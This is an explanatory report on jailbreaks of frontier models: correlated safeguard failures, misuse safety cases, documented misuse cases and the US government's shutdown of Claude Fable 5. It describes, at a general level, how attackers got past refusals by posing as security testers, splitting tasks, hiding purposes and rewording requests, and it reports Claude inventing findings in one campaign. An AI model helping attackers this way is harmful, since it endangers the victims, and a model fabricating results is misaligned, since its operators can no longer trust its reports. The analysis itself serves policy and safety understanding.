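The argument is stronger for steps that happen outside the chatbot. OpenAI points out that even capable criminal groups and mid-tier states lack some of the skills, money and hardware needed for these attacks, and must avoid detection by the target's defenders. For biological weapons, it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with practical problems, so frequent refusals and bans would cause real delays. Someone who attacks many poorly protected computers needs far fewer steps, and OpenAI lists this as a separate concern.

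### When safeguards fail together

Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If one trick defeats all three safeguards, so that they always miss the same requests, 10% of harmful requests get through. The same safeguards can thus let through between one harmful request in 1,000 and one in ten, and most real cases lie somewhere between. For example, if the second safeguard missed half of what the first one missed, and the third missed 80% of what remained, the share getting through would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%.

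OpenAI's tests of its monitoring give a rough idea of how much the failures of two real checks overlap. The company reported how often its system caught dangerous activity from the request, from the answer and overall. It didn't explain how it combined the results, but the figures are consistent with counting activity as caught if either check flagged it. The fourth column below shows the share that both checks would miss if they failed independently.

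| Subject | Missed in the request | Missed in the answer | Expected if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

On this reading, the system missed about four times as much as independent checks would have. In cybersecurity, checking the request as well as the answer lowered the miss rate by less than one percentage point. OpenAI chose difficult examples and used the same monitor for both sides of the conversation, so the two checks may share fewer misses in ordinary use. Still, these figures are a good reason not to rely on multiplying the checks' separate failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail.

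Some layers of defense share a weakness because they were trained on similar examples. OpenAI trains Sol's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This should help when unusual wording gets past only one of them, but it won't help when a request looks harmless under the policy both enforce, as dual-use requests often do.

Other layers depend on each other. To save computing power, OpenAI's fast classifiers pass suspicious conversations to a slower monitor, which makes the final decision. The slower monitor can't catch anything that the fast ones fail to pass on. If each stage misses 10% of the harmful requests it receives, the pair catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and misses 19%. Adding the second stage reduces false positives but can't reduce misses. OpenAI partly compensates by running several fast classifiers and passing on whatever any of them flags.

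Account bans have a similar weakness. If a jailbreak works without triggering a warning, the account may never look suspicious enough to review. Someone who triggers warnings with failed attempts before succeeding is much easier to catch than someone who buys a technique that already works.

Identity checks are more independent, since a prompt that gets past every classifier doesn't help anyone pass an identity check. But someone using a trusted security researcher's stolen account could get past the identity check, and their suspicious activity could also look normal. One stolen account would then weaken two layers, even though neither depends on how the model processes a prompt.

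### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer that expects some jailbreaks needs a reason to believe that the remaining risk is low enough. It can present that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards control the risk.

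*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second kind of argument for an imaginary company. The company first pays red-teamers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes them. It then estimates how much that delay would reduce the harm done by novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

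Suppose that a novice needs answers to 200 requests and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the person needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will give up first. In simplified form, the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × p

Here a is the number of attempts a year, p is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the expected damage from each success. The company calculates R with and without the safeguarded model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

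Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000. If they succeed 0.1% of the time without the model, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. An unrestricted model raises the success rate to 2% and the toll to 200. Safeguards cut the rate to 0.3% and the toll to 30, so the safeguarded model adds 20 expected deaths a year. The company can release the model only if that increase is below a limit it set beforehand. Writing down the figure makes it clear that someone is accepting a risk to other people's lives, which a phrase like "robust safeguards" tends to obscure.

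The argument must stay true after release, so the company keeps testing and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. It also promises to fix any dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that, with their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit. A month would be fast enough in that case, but not if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days.

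They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, and the result is directly proportional to that guess. The example also leaves out skilled attackers, who are central to OpenAI's concerns about cyberattacks. The calculation may be most useful for showing which assumptions a release depends on, so that others can challenge them.

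OpenAI prepared an internal report on Sol's safeguards, which its safety advisers used in recommending the release. The public summary describes the threats and the layers of protection but leaves out details that could help attackers. This precaution is sensible, but outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Every safeguard so far is meant to control a model that already has dangerous knowledge. A developer could instead remove that knowledge from the training data, so that even a successful jailbreak would reveal less. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text relevant to biological threats and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

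The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than existing methods that developers apply after the main training. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering. Filtering is especially promising for open-weight models, because users can remove other safeguards but can't easily restore knowledge the model never learned.

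But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A chatbot that can browse the web may therefore recover some of what the filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one layer among several. Their models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, which may be able to infer more of the missing information. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell without being explicitly trained to.

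Filtering training data works less well for cybersecurity, because the skills needed to find and fix software flaws are largely the ones needed to exploit them. Filtering also makes access tiers more expensive. A developer can quickly turn off a classifier for a vetted biologist, but a model that never learned the biology can't help the biologist. The developer would have to train a second model on the missing material and protect it from theft and jailbreaks.

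## What harm have jailbroken models done so far?

The case for releasing a model that somebody will jailbreak depends partly on how much harm follows. The documented harm so far is mostly stolen data, extortion and espionage. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which can review what banned customers asked Claude to do. Some of these customers tricked the model into helping. Others apparently made requests that the safeguards allowed, so better resistance to jailbreaks would not have stopped them.

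### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

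Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate security companies and that it was helping to test defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. This was a simple jailbreak. A real security tester could truthfully make the same claim about testing defences, and Claude could not tell the difference from the conversation alone.

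Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. But Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

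Claude mainly helped the group work faster and attack many targets at once. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, and a well-funded spy agency could have assigned people to run them, so the share of the work Claude did doesn't measure how much it added to the group's capabilities.

Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity. The company spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them. By then the group had taken data from some victims and had apparently handed its access to other teams, which a ban could not undo.

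Three months before that disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large-scale extortion operation that also used Claude Code. Anthropic identified the operation in June 2025. The attacker got into victims' networks through compromised VPNs, which staff use to connect remotely, and people directed the work much more closely than in GTG-1002. Anthropic presented the case as an example of criminals looking for ways around its safeguards. That could mean deceiving the model or simply using it until somebody noticed, so the case is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than GTG-1002.

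The same announcement described a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to write ransomware and then sold it. This is a clearer example of uplift, because the criminal would have struggled to write the ransomware alone.

### Criminals and spies in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse.

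| Operation | Who ran it | What Claude added | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | Rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Did nearly all the work in one theft through a software supplier | Data from about 200 of the supplier's customers |
| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted |
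| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Helped write a new exploit and a search engine for exposing political opponents | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |

Anthropic describes in detail what these attackers did with Claude but says little about how they got it to cooperate. Some of the work, such as scanning code for exposed passwords, also has legitimate uses, so Claude may have done it without being tricked. Rebuilding malware until no security product detects it is harder to justify. The attackers may have disguised that purpose, or Claude may simply have failed to refuse.

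Several groups also used stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them to blend in with the owners' traffic. A stolen key helps an attacker evade account checks, but it doesn't turn off refusal training or classifiers, so the attackers still had to get Claude to do the work.

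All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stricter cyber safeguards. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of the nine months, so attackers had little time to learn its weaknesses.

Other claims about jailbreaks are less detailed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They also cite a report that Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. The training suggests Boko Haram finds jailbreaks useful, but it isn't evidence that one has contributed to a particular attack.

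### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and the government took online welfare and pension services down as a precaution. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" this, but Downing Street said only that the speed and nature suggested it.

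Nobody has publicly traced the DWP attack to a jailbroken model. The UK government hasn't named a suspect or said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Nor has it identified the AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attack's speed alone doesn't show whether it involved a jailbroken Claude or an open-weight model that never needed jailbreaking. Canada's government made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day, and KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) noted that neither government had shown its evidence.

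A week earlier, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using red-teaming software that lets an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency linked the lower cost of attacks to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attacks that use open models could keep increasing even if nobody jailbroke a closed model again.

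### Rockets and propaganda

In the clearest recent example of people working around a model's refusals, Anthropic found a group of engineers in northern Yemen using Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers got others through by hiding what the software was for and spreading the work over many sessions.

The engineers ran several copies of Claude as a small software team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They also test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic discovered the group through its own investigations and banned the accounts, but it has evidence that the engineers had already built simulation software that works without Claude. It has no evidence that they put a working weapon into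 service.

A Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic got mixed results from Claude. The operator used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and carried on. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security action against them, but Claude refused. The operator used claims from anonymous sources instead, so the refusal didn't stop the propaganda but may have protected those people. Anthropic first found the operation through a tip from outside investigators.

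### Biology: five cases and one trial

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and the company doesn't claim they intended harm.

In one case, researchers wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They used an unauthorised platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, which led to the investigation that uncovered the platform. Its developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

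Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The safeguards reduced what the researcher got from the misuse but didn't stop it.

The other three cases needed no jailbreak. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were working on less clear-cut problems. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell these uses apart and that only trusted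 users should get the strongest biological capabilities.

None of these cases shows whether a chatbot can help a beginner do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, using AI models from mid-2025. Among the novices with a language model, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

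Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, and its logarithm has an approximate 95% confidence interval of:

ln(0.79) ± 1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76)

As a ratio, the interval runs from about 0.22 to 2.8, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of success by more than three-quarters, nearly tripled it, or had any effect in between. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

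The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't let most beginners do this work, since about 95% of the participants who had one failed. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried. It also doesn't show what newer models can do. Anthropic considers its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it no longer gives that assurance for its current models. The trial also can't show how much a model helps a trained virologist, who already has the practical skills that beginners lack.

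### Would attackers get the same help elsewhere?

People who play down jailbreaks often argue that attackers could get the same help without one, and for ordinary cybercrime the evidence largely supports them. The weaknesses attackers are exploiting with AI are not new, and the NCSC said the tools offered no capability that a typical attacker lacked, as Martin reported. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC considered it almost certain that most cyber threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The chikungunya platform shows how easily a user can take a refused request to another company's model.

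Illegal resellers often sell access to the same closed models through stolen keys, so their customers still need a jailbreak to get past the developer's refusals and classifiers. An open-weight model can substitute for a jailbroken closed model, because the user can remove its safeguards. How much a jailbreak adds therefore depends on how much more capable the closed models are than the best open-weight ones.

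AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. At that lag, the cyber abilities a closed model had in January would be freely available between May and August. If the length of task models can complete doubled every six months, to pick an illustrative rate, closed models could handle tasks 1.6 to 2.2 times as long as open-weight models could. Jailbreaking a closed model gives an attacker its abilities before they are freely available, and possibly before defenders have used similar models to find and fix their own flaws.

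Some attackers clearly think the best closed models are worth a lot of effort to reach. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. The wider trade in API keys doesn't prove that buyers need the strongest model, because stolen access also provides free computing and hides who is responsible. But neither benefit explains why someone would target an unreleased model.

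The argument is hardest to judge in biology. AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks, and open-weight developers could leave biological knowledge out of training, which would be impractical to do with hacking skills. The substitute that the bird flu researcher found was a weaker Claude model that provided little help. If substitutes are that much worse, blocking the best model still prevents some harm.

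### What the record leaves out

Developers can report only the misuse they find. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators identified them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) noted that 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to write malware. If Anthropic caught nine in ten of the accounts used for malicious cyber activity, it missed about 90. If it caught one in ten, it missed about 7,500. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published number which estimate is closer.

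Developers probably miss the most effective jailbreaks most often, because those trigger no warnings. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, at peak rates of several per second, which helped developers detect it. A careful person who asks a few well-disguised questions a week looks much like any other customer. A small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

A count of banned accounts can also exaggerate the harm, because one person may open several accounts and many attempts fail. Anthropic's estimates of what Claude contributed are hard to check because outsiders can't read the conversations. Other sources sometimes provide partial corroboration. For example, Anthropic noted that Microsoft had independently described one of the methods that GTG-20006 used to steal data through hotel wifi.

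Confidentiality rules also hide some of the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of biological and chemical jailbreaks, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, their programmes require researchers to keep their findings secret even after a fix. Other companies may not respond to a report at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better reporting. But companies that don't follow up such reports are unlikely to learn whether criminals have found the same jailbreak.

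The least is known about what people do with open-weight models. Someone who runs one on their own computer leaves no records with its developer, and the victim of an attack may notice only that it was unusually fast. If closed models become harder to jailbreak and criminals switch to open ones, developers will have fewer cases to report even if the number of attacks stays the same.

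## What happened when the US government acted on a reported jailbreak?

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government forced Anthropic to take the model offline. The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got the model to do security work that Anthropic meant it to refuse. Anthropic knew of no harm from a jailbroken Fable 5 at the time. Four weeks later, after talks with the government, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general release, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it.

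### From Amazon's test to the shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Its filters were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had let the US government and AISI test the safeguards before the release. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

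Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in Anthropic's main product. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading company's models.

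The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21pm Washington time, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, or face criminal and civil penalties.

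Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreign customers living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Both models were offline by 10pm.

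Checking people as they logged in wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, pointed out that many companies had built Claude into their own software. A foreign employee could use the model through a sales tool without opening an Anthropic account.

Lutnick apparently intended the full shutdown. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter, realised that the models would have to go offline, and called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

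### The government's case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that his letter gave no specific details of the danger. The rest of the government's case came mostly from one adviser's public post and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The adviser was David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar". On 13 June he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account, in which officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, and added that Anthropic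 itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

This is a fair challenge to Anthropic. In April the company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Two months later it sold a Mythos-class model to anyone who wanted one, and justified the change by pointing to the safeguards. A report that someone had got past those safeguards was bound to alarm officials who had taken the company's warnings seriously.

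Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to build a framework for vetting AI models. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

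A source close to Anthropic disputes this, telling Fox Business that the first call from officials included no details of the jailbreak, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Without a public record of the calls, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Amodei may have said the finding wasn't serious, and officials may have taken that as a refusal.

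An official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). That was true, and Anthropic had said at launch that one was possible. But the same complaint would apply to every company that has released a chatbot since 2022.

The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Officials had been upset that Anthropic's expanding list of Mythos users included a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of having ties to China.

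Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access when discussing the Fable jailbreak. A source close to the company said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company for refusing to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute influenced the controls. But some officials apparently wanted restrictions before they heard of Amazon's jailbreak, so it is hard to know whether the same report about another company's model would have had the same effect.

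### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, argued that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that a standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

The premise is well supported, since AISI has broken every system it has tested. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which standard the government wanted. Requiring a model to have no jailbreaks would keep every chatbot off the market, but it would be much easier for a developer to comply with a rule to quickly fix any jailbreak the government reports. Sacks said he wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had patched this one. But Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody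 could bypass, which no company could have provided.

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its later account, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

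These results show that the output in Amazon's report gave an attacker little or no uplift. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Amazon's researchers had used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If weaker models can find all the flaws in a test, the test can't show whether a jailbroken Fable 5 would find flaws they miss.

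Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 can't. Officials had good reason to worry if Amazon's technique let Fable 5 find those flaws. Otherwise, Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor.

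### Why "fix this code" has no clean boundary

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review the code's security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

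Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She thought that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

Her argument is persuasive because the defender's work produces most of what an attacker needs. A model can't repair a flaw without first finding it. Anyone can then compare the repaired code with the old version to see where the flaw was. To check that the repair works, the model has to write a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. Running that test against a computer that still has the old version can be the beginning of an attack. Security teams call this kind of code a proof of concept, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon was mainly concerned that the model would write it.

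If a filter allowed repairs but blocked proofs of concept, defenders would have to trust repairs they hadn't tested, and a skilled attacker could still write the proof of concept from the repaired code. Blocking repairs as well would make the model useless for much of ordinary programming.

The wording of a request doesn't help much either. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a model to fix some code is an attacker. If attackers and defenders word the request the same way, a filter can't tell them apart, and blocking the request stops 9,999 defenders for every attacker. If the filter finds a clue that is ten times as common in attackers' requests as in defenders', blocking only the requests with that clue still stops about 1,000 defenders for every attacker.

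The two groups differ mostly in facts outside the conversation, such as whether the person maintains the software and whether they will publish the repair or keep quiet and use the flaw. Anyone can download open-source code and paste it into a chatbot, so having the code doesn't show which group a person belongs to. A chatbot's developer can learn more about this from identity checks than from the request itself.

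More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop also reported that the government had left OpenAI's comparable Daybreak product alone. The signatories knew the field well, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is weaker evidence about what the researchers found.

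By Anthropic's definitions, the technique was still a minor jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused to look for security flaws, but it did much of the same work when the request was reworded. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were meant to block this behaviour as part of their safety margin. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, called it "the system working as intended". He and Moussouris are more convincing when they criticise where Anthropic drew the line than when they argue about whether Amazon's researchers crossed it.

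### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. The talks ended with the controls still in place. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak Amazon had reported, and government specialists tested the changes.

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so these users could get the capabilities that officials feared a jailbreak of Fable 5 would release. The government evidently trusted a list of known users more than a filter. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next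 day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company gave no figure for other ways of asking for the same help. Blocking over 99% of cases is a good result for a fix to one reported jailbreak, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5 became much harder to jailbreak overall.

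The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that Anthropic's first changes weren't good enough for CAISI and the NSA, which told the company it had to make more. Both accounts could be accurate, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fall short of what the government wants. But one source is the company under review and the other is an unnamed official, and neither explained what level of protection would have been enough.

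Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, share information about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. It is therefore unclear how much the new classifier and the promises each contributed to the decision.

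The settlement had a downside for programmers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported complaints that Fable 5 was more restricted on coding tasks than before, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models. Her earlier claim that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" was wrong if she meant that nobody could block it, but she was right that blocking it would hinder defenders.

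### Why GPT-5.6 Sol was treated differently

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

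OpenAI agreed, and when it announced Sol the next day, it wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The government approved each of the about 20 partners that got access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI warned that such restricted access shouldn't become the default. The government reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model (TechSpot, 2026).

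The request limited who could use Sol, not what the model would do for them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing, according to Fortune (2026). It made Sol generally available on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported Sam Altman as saying that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the government.

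| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious jailbreak reported by then | A narrow one, for finding and fixing flaws in code | Universal ones for cyber misuse, in every round of AISI's tests |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to get a licence for every foreign user | Asked OpenAI to begin with approved partners |
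| Who could use the model in the meantime | Nobody | About 20 organisations |
| How long the public waited | 19 days | 13 days |

If the seriousness of the jailbreaks had decided the outcome, Sol should have received the harsher treatment. In his remarks, Altman didn't say whether the "many changes" dealt with AISI's findings or how much weight US officials gave them.

A defender of the government could answer that Fable 5's safeguards were protecting something more dangerous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI said that Sol had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework, because in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one. A narrow jailbreak of a much stronger model could matter more than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one.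 But the gap in capability seems too small to explain the whole difference, since *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described Sol as comparable to Mythos 5, and Amazon's report showed Fable 5 doing only what weaker models could do.

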